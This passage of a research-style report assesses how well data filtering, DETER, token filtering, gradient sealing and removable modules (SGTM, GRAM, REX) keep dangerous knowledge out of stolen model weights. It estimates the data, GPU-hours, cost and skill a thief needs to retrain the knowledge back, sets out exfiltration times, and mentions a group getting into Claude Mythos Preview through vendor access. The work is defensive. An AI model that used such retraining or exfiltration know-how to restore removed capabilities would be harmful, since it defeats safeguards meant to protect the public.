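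This should carry some weight, since Anthropic can run experiments that outsiders can't afford, but the employee gave no figures. One of the Deep Ignorance researchers replied by asking how thorough the filter had been, which tests Anthropic had used, and whether it had replaced the missing documents with harmless biology. Without answers, it's hard to tell whether filtering itself fails on large models or whether the problem was how Anthropic did it.

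Anthropic also judged filtering by whether it could make a model unhelpful to would-be weapon makers even when the model has research tools, which is a demanding standard. Filtering that falls short of it can still be worth having as insurance against theft.

### Which closed developers filter their training data

OpenAI has been the most specific about what it filters. Its *GPT-4o System Card* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information among the material that its classifiers remove from training data. OpenAI describes this filtering as an extra layer of defence and says most of the effective safeguards come after pre-training, because filtering alone can't address harms that depend on context. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, with particular attention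 to biosecurity.

OpenAI's statements about later models are vaguer. In a passage on training data, its *GPT-5* safety page mentions classifiers that screen out "harmful or sensitive content" and gives sexual material involving minors as an example. In the GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI says only that it filtered the data "for quality and safety", and it entered "N/A" in the optional space for other information about data processing. OpenAI may well be using the same weapons filter as before, or a better one, but outsiders can't confirm this from these documents.

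Meta also says it filters, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* describes protections for the Muse Spark model that start with the training data. Anthropic's position is harder to establish. O'Brien and colleagues list the report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 among documents in which developers mention filtering harmful content. A participant in the online discussion of Anthropic's decision wrote that the company had filtered some weapons material for Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the level that required ASL-3 protections, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. More recently, Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version of a model needs its own training run.

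A developer might produce both versions more cheaply by training one filtered model, copying it, and continuing to train the copy on the removed documents for vetted scientists. This works because a filtered model can learn the missing subject from enough good data, but so can a stolen filtered model. The developer would also have a complete model to protect again.

Developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge any of these filters. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or with what effect on the finished model. A researcher told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were "incredibly secretive" about pre-training, for competitive reasons and over copyright concerns. Developers also have security reasons to withhold some details, since a list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read.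 Publishing the share of data removed, or test scores with and without the filter, would carry much less risk.

In these statements, no developer gives theft of the weights as a reason for filtering. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* discusses the security of the weights separately from its measures against chemical and biological misuse. Even O'Brien and colleagues, who recommend filtering for closed models, argue mainly that classifiers will sometimes fail to stop a determined user. The Anthropic employee did mention theft, acknowledging that a model without dangerous knowledge would be safer if stolen. Anthropic still chose to rely on classifiers, even though a thief would run the model without them.

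## The cost of teaching the knowledge back: the DETER experiments

A thief who steals a filtered model can try to teach it the missing subject, so the filter's value depends on how much training that takes. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi of EPFL in Switzerland published DETER, a method for making this reteaching take longer. It trains a model on filtered data but regularly interrupts that training to make the model worse at predicting the documents the filter removed.

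### How DETER works

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error on that text, known as the loss, is

L(θ) = average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens),

where θ stands for the model's weights. Ordinary training works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. DETER does this on the filtered data. Once every 50 steps, it also takes a step in the rising direction on removed text. In simplified form, the two updates are

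ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; filtered text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ; removed text).

Here η is the learning rate, and c sets how much larger the suppression step is. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 5 for most models and c = 3 for the largest. The extra steps increase compute by about 2%.

The DETER experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because even small models learn enough of it to measure, and because it is closely related to biology, which a developer would want to keep. Glarou and Jaggi scored a collection of educational web pages for medical content and removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of the text. In a test, this filter caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. The suppression steps used only the highest-scoring documents, which made up 5% of the original text.

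The timing of the suppression mattered a great deal. When Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of suppression to a finished model with 521 million weights, teaching the knowledge back took only 1.06 times as much text as it did for a model with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times as much for DETER.

They also had to keep the two kinds of step apart. Training programs store running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps a separate set for suppression. When a small model used one set for both, its medical loss before any attack was far higher, but it was no harder to retrain and its knowledge of biology was badly damaged. As with unlearning, a model's apparent ignorance before an attack was a poor guide to how hard it would be to retrain.

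### Twenty times as much retraining

For the attack, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of a model trained without a filter. They tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that reached this loss fastest. The comparison included the unlearning method RMU, applied to an already filtered model, and token filtering, which hides individual medical words instead of whole documents.

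| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

*Millions of tokens of medical papers needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.*

DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold at the smallest model size to twentyfold at the largest. But the larger models were also originally trained on more data, about 20 tokens per weight. As a share of that original training, the retraining needed to undo DETER stayed between 0.010% and 0.017%, while for filtering alone it fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. The retraining needed to undo DETER therefore seems to grow roughly in proportion to the original training. Glarou and Jaggi trained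 each model only once, and results from four small sizes are weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

The damage was mainly to medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam-style questions. When this loss rises by x, the typical probability the model gives each token of the answer is multiplied by e^(−x). Compared with the unfiltered model, the 1-billion-weight DETER model's typical probability was 98% lower for medical answers, 45% lower for biology and 15% lower for general subjects. Filtering alone reduced it by 72%, 36% and 3%.

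Most of the harm to biology therefore came from the filter. RMU and token filtering did more harm, each lowering the probability of biology answers by about two thirds. Losses this large would be serious in a commercial model that biologists use, though a developer removing a subject narrower than medicine should need to cut less.

### Why the Deep Ignorance filter lasted so much longer

In the DETER experiments, 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering. In the Deep Ignorance study, the filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens, about three thousand times as many. The two studies differ in several ways.

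| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject | Biological threats | Medicine as a whole |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 1 billion weights |
| Original training | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens |
| Amount removed | 8% to 9% of documents (strong filter) | 20% of tokens |
| Relevant documents found in tests | 98% | 99% |
| Text used for retraining | Papers behind the test questions | General medical papers |
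| What counts as recovery | Correct answers about the subject | Low loss on other medical papers |

Model size explains only part of the gap. Even as a share of original training, the Deep Ignorance attack was more than a hundred times longer. Differences in how thoroughly the data was filtered don't explain the rest, because both filters caught nearly all the documents they targeted.

The subject probably matters more. Medicine appears in all kinds of writing, and one classifier labeled only about 23% of the documents in the web collection as having no medical words. So a model can learn a good deal of medicine from the documents a filter keeps. Detailed knowledge of how to enhance a virus appears in far fewer places.

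The biggest difference between the studies is that Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on PubMed text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested facts. At the average length of the papers O'Brien and colleagues used, 0.10 million tokens is about sixteen papers. A model can't learn medicine from so few, but it can learn a medical paper's sections, stock phrases and way of reporting statistics. Glarou and Jaggi had trained their models on web pages, so even the unfiltered model was probably not very used to research papers. The filtered 1-billion-weight model started only 0.21 behind it in loss, and learning the style may have been enough to close that gap. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had included many academic papers in the last phase of training.

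Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. They checked the 521-million-weight models' medical answers at the moment each one caught up on PubMed text. These figures show how far the loss on correct answers was above the unfiltered model's:

| Method | Before retraining | After matching on PubMed text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
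| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering with DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

After retraining, the model with filtering alone predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but its medical answers were no better than before. Judged by those answers, the attack undid none of the effect of filtering but almost all of what RMU had added to it. This fits the earlier evidence that RMU mostly hides knowledge.

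A thief wants correct answers, so Deep Ignorance's test of answers is more relevant. DETER's twentyfold advantage is useful for comparing defences under the same attack, but multiplying it by 300 million tokens would not meaningfully estimate how much training would restore the knowledge in a larger model.

DETER's benefit is also smaller when measured by how well the models answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the original training, or 8 million and 16 million tokens. The DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the models with filtering alone, but they did as well as the token-filtered models.

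It is unclear why DETER slows learning. The models may retain less medical knowledge, or their weights may be arranged in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. If the arrangement is responsible, an attacker might be able to change it. Rosati and colleagues retrained filtered models faster by rescaling some of the models' weights. Glarou and Jaggi did not test DETER against that attack.

### Filtering single words

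In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to fix two problems with filtering whole documents. Document filtering discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts, and it misses short dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the web collection as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Models can also learn from short passages. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

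Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to identify medical tokens using the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then tested two ways of handling the medical tokens, neither of which trains the model to predict them. Masking leaves the tokens in the model's input, while removal replaces each one with a blank marker.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect of filtering as

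slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss.

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. At the largest size, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of these models listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

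The figure of 7,000 describes how little the model knew before an attack. The effect on retraining was much smaller. To match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, the largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU version, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Retraining therefore took about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found only a twofold difference at 1 billion weights, perhaps because they set their document filter to let fewer medical documents through.

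Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective. A developer who discovers the problem midway through training can't fully correct it by filtering the remaining training data.

Errors in the classifier also weakened the filter considerably. A stricter threshold helped make up for them, especially in larger models, but it did some harm to everything else the models learned. Combining token filtering with DETER might work better than either alone, but Glarou and Jaggi left that for future work.

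### Blocking the gradients

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, from September 2026, targets the mechanism that fine-tuning depends on. The layers of many current models contain units called gates. A gate combines its weights w and its input h into a number u = w·h, then passes u through a function φ. Fine-tuning changes the gate's weights in proportion to

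φ′(u) × h,

multiplied by a factor from the rest of the network. When u is strongly negative, φ is almost flat, so φ′(u) is close to zero and the weights barely change.

To find the gates that matter, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and records where u rises most. The developer then goes back to the original model and trains it to keep u below a negative threshold τ at those gates whenever it reads forbidden text. The penalty is

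L_seal = average of max(0, u − τ)².

Further training suppresses answers on the forbidden subject and protects the model's other abilities. Because sealing acts on how a model learns, a developer can apply it even to a model that never had the knowledge, so in principle it could add protection to a filtered model.

The results so far are modest. After retraining on WMDP biology text, an unprotected Zephyr-7B scored 65.4%, an RMU version 34.8% and the sealed version 34.1%. Sealing beat RMU by less than a point, but the attack was probably too weak to show a difference between them, since Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU's effect on the same model with ten harmless examples. The lead was slightly larger on cybersecurity, where the sealed version scored 30.2% and the best alternative 31.1%.

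Results were mixed in tests on facts about invented authors. Sealing slowed learning in several small models, but it did not protect Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, when the attacker's facts differed from the developer's. That model scored 92.9% on reproducing the facts with sealing and 90.9% without any defence. In a smaller model, sealing reduced the average slope of the chosen gates on forbidden text by only about a quarter, which left ample slope for fine-tuning to use.

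### The computing bill

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

C = 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each weight takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and four more to work out the gradients. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and P counts only these active weights.

Suppose a thief has a model with 100 billion active weights and retrains it on 300 million tokens, about as many as in the Deep Ignorance attack. The cost is

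6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 450,000 seconds, or 125 hours. That speed is realistic for a well-run job, since O'Brien and colleagues averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ on each GPU when they trained their models. Their attack was less efficient, taking about 34 GPU-hours when the formula gives about 9. At that efficiency, the thief would need nearly 500 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $5,000 even at $10 an hour.

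A leading model might need more retraining than the small ones in these experiments. The last two rows below assume that the retraining needed grows in proportion to the amount of original training, and that the developer trained the stolen model on 10 trillion tokens.

| Basis for the estimate | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DETER at 1 billion weights | 2.09 million | 0.9 |
| Deep Ignorance attack | 300 million | 125 |
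| DETER, same share of original training (0.010%) | 1 billion | About 420 |
| Deep Ignorance, same share (0.055%) | 5.5 billion | About 2,300 |

None of these figures is the price of full recovery. The Deep Ignorance attack ended with the filtered models still behind, and the DETER estimates refer only to predicting medical papers. But even ten times the largest estimate would be 23,000 GPU-hours, or $230,000 at $10 an hour. Most amateurs couldn't pay that, but it is less than the $1 million that RAND allows for an attack by a cybercrime syndicate, so the cost of computing alone would not stop a well-funded thief.

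### What would still hold a thief back

The thief needs suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to get than computing power. They suggest collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars, but note that researchers don't yet understand how much the text's quality affects the result.

Hardware is an obstacle because the whole model has to fit in memory, even though the computing estimate depends on active weights. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits fills 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Changing all the weights with AdamW, a common training method, takes about four times as much memory, or about 100 GPUs. On 100 GPUs, 125 GPU-hours of work would take 75 minutes, so the thief needs a large cluster for a short time.

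LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, would reduce the requirement. At 4 bits per weight, the frozen model would take up 500 gigabytes, so a single server with eight such GPUs might be enough.

Retraining also takes skill. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, attacks using the learning rates just above and below the best one took longer or never reached the target. Attacks also took longer when they used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) from the one used in the original training, and a thief may not know which one that was. Retraining can also harm other abilities. By the time the 521-million-weight DETER model had caught up on PubMed text, its general answers had become noticeably worse.

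The thief also has to be able to tell whether the retraining worked. The filtered medical models got better at predicting the text of research papers before their answers improved. A stolen model retrained on virology could likewise write convincingly about the subject but get the details wrong, and a thief without that expertise might not notice.

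## Removable knowledge modules: SGTM and GRAM

Filtering leaves a developer with a model that can't help even customers who need the missing subject for legitimate work. Developers already sell such expertise to vetted customers. Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

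Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so this arrangement doesn't protect against theft, but it lets Anthropic vary access by subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests, and any that looked like hacking, to an older model. The company planned to lift the biology safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cyber ones on.

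To offer the same choice with filtering, a developer would need a separate training run for each combination of subjects. Two newer methods aim to produce several versions of a model from one training run by confining knowledge of a dangerous subject to weights that the developer can delete.

### How SGTM works

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which works as follows:

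1. The developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the dangerous subject. In the largest experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token.
2. A classifier divides the training text into passages that are clearly about the subject, passages that clearly aren't, and unlabelled text.
3. On text about the subject, the model predicts the next token with all its weights. The training program works out the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for the general weights, so that only the reserved weights change.
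4. On text that is clearly about something else, the program switches off the reserved weights, so the general weights learn to manage without them.
5. On unlabelled text, all the weights learn in the ordinary way.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes the subject.

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is how it handles dangerous documents that the classifier misses. A model trained on filtered data learns from these documents as it would from any others. Under SGTM, the reserved weights have already learned the subject from labelled text. The model relies on those weights when it processes missed documents on the same subject, so training mostly adjusts them, an effect researchers call absorption.

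Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by comparing the size of the gradients in each group of weights. Text on the removed subject produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than other text did. But both kinds of text produced gradients of almost equal size in the general weights, which would suggest more leakage than the team found. They think the direction of the gradients probably matters too, so the explanation is incomplete.

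### Results with missing labels

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%.

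Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest bilingual model, with 64 million weights, SGTM's leakage was at most 2%, even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English, whereas virology shares much of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

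A harder test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues measured each loss as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that could be cut for the same result. In biology, the loss was 95% and 96% with the filters and 99% with SGTM. In the related subjects, it was 7% with the weak filter, 38% with SGTM and 67% with the strict filter. The SGTM model also lost 5% in general knowledge, while the filtered models improved because they used the freed training time on other articles.

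The team then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology text needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

Undoing SGTM took seven times as much text as undoing RMU. Recovery took about two thirds as much text as all the biology in the Wikipedia collection, which was only about 137 million tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The effect of filtering lasted far longer here than in the DETER experiments, probably in part because the Wikipedia models had already learned the style of the text used to retrain them.

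Some of SGTM's resistance might come from its being a slightly worse model overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM's general knowledge. In that comparison, SGTM's knowledge removal took about as long to undo as the weak filter's. SGTM also regained biology knowledge faster at the start, which suggests that deletion had removed some of it only superficially.

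The complete model, with its reserved weights still in place, has a more serious problem. Vetted customers would be paying for its biology, but under the default settings it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, which is equivalent to losing 85% of the compute. Letting biology text change more of the weights cut that loss to 30%, but deletion then removed less, and the reduced model's loss in biology fell from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants to sell good biology to vetted customers may therefore have to leave more of it in the reduced model, which a thief could steal.

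### GRAM: a module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several subjects. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a group of neurons to every layer for each subject. If x is the input to that part of a layer, the output is

E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x).

E₀ is the general part. E₁ to E₄ are modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off or deleted. Turning the four modules on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run.

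A module always learns from text on its own subject. In the main experiments, the general weights also learned from about half of that text. Training the general weights on more of it makes the complete model better at the subject but leaves more knowledge behind after the module is deleted, the same trade-off as in SGTM.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 matches the ordinary model. They first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic:

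| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high because a model can predict much of a simple story about aliens after reading only other simple stories. GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning.

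GRAM also performed much like filtering in a more realistic test, which used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of the four subjects. Roland and colleagues tried to restore a removed subject by fine-tuning the model on about 0.5 million tokens, repeated up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with roughly 300 times as much distinct text. The GRAM test is therefore evidence only about resistance to a thief with a small collection of documents, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more text to recover some of the knowledge.

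The team repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. The larger models also recovered less after fine-tuning, but the attack used the same amount of text at every size, so they received less text relative to their size. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A thief would care more about how well the stolen model answers than about how far it trails the complete version.

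GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. Without its modules, a GRAM model with 400 million weights had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a filtered model. However, Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as scans or papers in other languages, and a module trained on few labelled examples of them might absorb less. The team lists this as an open question.

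A simpler alternative did about as well as GRAM in most tests. It trains a filtered model, then uses LoRA to train a small add-on, or adapter, for each subject. The adapters worked less well than GRAM's modules when several were on at once. When half the labels were missing, the base model retained as much of the knowledge meant to be removed as an ordinary filtered model did.

Nobody has tested GRAM on a leading developer's largest models or in its usual training process. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, not whether they could do dangerous tasks. They also don't know whether training a model afterwards to follow instructions would weaken the separation. GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic says it is "not sure it ever will be."

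### Removable experts in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require a new pre-training run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., October 2026) presents REX, a method for moving dangerous knowledge into removable parts of an already trained model. REX applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which part of each layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

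REX finds the experts that the model uses much more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. It copies eight of these in each layer and weakens the originals. In further training, dangerous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the original experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remains.

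On the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this reduced the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and the general MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. But deleting the experts was responsible for less than half of the drop in biology:

| Version of the model | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| REX, with the added experts | 80.8% |
| Experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% |
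| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, which are then deleted | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned after the experts are deleted | 63.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% score, which shows that a developer can reattach the experts, fine-tune the complete model to follow instructions, and delete the experts again without most of the dangerous knowledge returning. A thief with the reduced model has no experts to reattach, so the relevant figure for theft is 63.0%. That is almost exactly the score after deletion without RMU, which suggests that fine-tuning undid RMU and left only the drop caused by deleting the experts. The results for another model, Intern-S2, fit the same pattern, but in Gemma 4 some of the suppression survived.

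This fine-tuning text contained no life-science material, and Jin and colleagues did not test an attack with dangerous text. REX still did better than RMU alone, since the same fine-tuning brought Qwen's score back to 78.8% when only RMU had been used. REX may be a useful improvement for a developer that can't afford to retrain, but it would leave a thief with much more dangerous knowledge to start from than a well-filtered model would.

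### Where to keep the complete model

Deleting a module protects only the copy from which the developer deletes it. A thief who takes the complete model also gets the module and can leave it on. No published experiment has tested these methods against the theft of a developer's stored models, so the comparison below is based on how the methods work and assumes that a model without the module really lacks the knowledge.

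The cheapest arrangement is to put the complete model on every server and have software turn modules on or off for each customer. This would protect against ordinary users who try to trick the model into answering, because the model would be running without the module, but not against anyone who copies the weights or an employee who can load them and change the setting. Against theft, it would be no better than giving Fable and Mythos the same weights.

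A developer could instead put the reduced model on most servers and keep the complete one at a small protected site for vetted customers. An outsider who broke into an ordinary server, or a dishonest worker at most of the companies that host the model, would then get only the reduced version. The developer would have fewer machines to defend and fewer people to screen. But it would have to reserve hardware for customers who may not use it all the time, and an insider at the protected site could still steal the complete model.

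To protect against some of those insiders, the developer could store the module apart from the other weights, under the control of different staff, and join the two only in the memory of machines at the protected site. If nobody could authorise the joining alone, an employee with access to only one store could not assemble the complete model. Two employees working together still could, and so could a state's hackers if they reached the machines while the parts were joined.

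| Who gains access | Complete model everywhere | Complete model at a protected site | Module in separate custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on an ordinary server | Gets the module | Gets the reduced model | Gets the reduced model |
| Employee or host's worker who can load the public model | Gets the module | Gets the reduced model | Gets the reduced model |
| One insider with access to the protected site's storage | Gets the module | Gets the module | Gets one part |
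| Insiders who control both parts | Get the module | Get the module | Get the module |
| State hackers on the machines serving vetted customers | Get the module | Get the module | Get the module while it is in use |
| Intruder using a vetted customer's account | Can use the module | Can use the module | Can use the module |

None of the arrangements stops intruders who come in through access meant for trusted users, as the Discord group did with Claude Mythos Preview.

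A module is also much easier to smuggle out than a whole model. In the largest GRAM experiment, each module had 351 million weights, about 7% as many as the 5-billion-weight model. At the same proportion, a module for a model with a trillion weights would fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Sending it at 1 megabyte a second would take 39 hours, or less than two and a half hours with sixteenfold compression, while sending the uncompressed model would take 23 days. A thief who already had the reduced model would need only the module. To get the same delay for the module as for the model, the developer would have to limit outgoing data from the module's store to about a fourteenth of the rate. That may be practical, because the store doesn't have to send answers to the public.

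The developer also has to protect the complete model during training. GRAM trains the modules together with everything else, so the main training cluster holds the complete model, and saved copies and backups contain the modules too. Moving one finished copy to a protected site does little good if the others stay where they were. With LoRA adapters, the developer can instead train the filtered model on the main cluster and add the dangerous subject later, inside the protected site. The main cluster would then never hold a complete model, but the developer would give up GRAM's better handling of unlabelled text.

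A thief who stole the reduced model without the module could still retrain it or give it documents on the missing subject. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one participant asked whether removal would still help once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. A defender of GRAM replied that the developer of a closed model could monitor the information people give it and step in before the model produced dangerous instructions. That works for customers of the service, but the developer couldn't monitor someone running a stolen copy.

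## What the protection is worth: the cases compared and a worked calculation

Knowledge removal helps only if the person who gets the model can't put the knowledge back or find it elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These don't always go together, so they don't form a single scale from amateurs to states. Restoring removed knowledge usually takes suitable documents, technical skill and knowledge of the subject, but a software engineer who can retrain a model may know nothing about viruses, and a virologist may never have trained one.

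| Case | Who gets the model | Their skill and data | What removal would deny them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Anyone with the torrent link | Mostly amateurs; some can fine-tune | Almost nothing, since spam and scams need only fluent writing |
| Miqu leak, 2024 | Anyone on Hugging Face or 4chan | Hobbyists, some able to fine-tune, few with specialist papers | Weapons knowledge, until somebody shares a restored copy |
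| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A small group with a vendor's access but no weights | Good at finding a way in; no means of retraining | Biology, but not the cyber skill that Anthropic's partners needed |
| Engineer who copies weights (hypothetical) | One person, then perhaps a new employer | Can retrain a model; probably knows little about weapons | Weapons knowledge, unless they recruit a specialist |
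| Employee or tester with an unprotected version | One person on the developer's machines | Varies; a tester may be an expert in the subject | Nothing, if that version is complete |
| Criminal theft (hypothetical) | About ten professionals | Can pay for retraining; know computers better than biology | Weapons knowledge for a time; little cyber skill |
| State theft (hypothetical) | An intelligence service | Has specialists, papers and hardware | Perhaps days or weeks of use |

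### A formula for the value

A simple formula can combine the main considerations:

value = p × H × (1 − r) × (1 − s)

- p is the chance that the developer loses the weights in a particular way while the model is still useful to a thief.
- H is the added harm to expect after such a loss if the weights contain the dangerous knowledge, compared with what the holder could do without any AI.
- r is the chance that the holder restores the knowledge after the developer has removed it.
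- s is the share of H that the holder could cause with other models anyway.

The figures below are illustrative, and H is the same in both cases.

State theft: 0.20 × H × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.016H

Public leak: 0.05 × H × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0175H

In the first case, a state has a one-in-five chance of stealing the weights, which is plausible given the companies' security ratings. If it succeeds, it has a nine-in-ten chance of restoring the removed knowledge. Other models could enable only a fifth of the harm, because a state would steal a leading model for expertise that weaker models lack. In the second case, a leak is less likely, and the people who download the model are less able to restore the knowledge. Open-weight models could already enable half of the harm, because an amateur mostly needs established facts.

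The two results, 0.016H and 0.0175H, are too close for the difference to mean anything, although the state is four times as likely to get the weights. In practice, H probably differs between the two cases. A leak gives the model to many people, any of whom might be reckless. A state with an established weapons programme already has experts, so it gains less from the model's knowledge. But some states have less expertise, and in February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

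The size of H is also disputed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models helped people do much more than they could with the internet alone. Studies of laboratory tasks gave mixed results. But the review also cites evidence that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Studies of older models may therefore understate H for the models a thief would want now.

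For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

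An extra 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If all of that risk came from one lost model, removal would prevent about 20 of those deaths in either case, by this formula. That figure is too high because one model would presumably account for only part of the risk, but it would be far too low if an epidemic killed millions. Some of the risk already exists, because OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in 2025, years before most of the experts expected it.

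### Which figures matter most

In the next table, one figure changes at a time and the others stay at their starting values. The ranges are judgements too, wide enough to cover most reasonable opinions.

| Figure changed | Range for state theft | Value | Range for public leak | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
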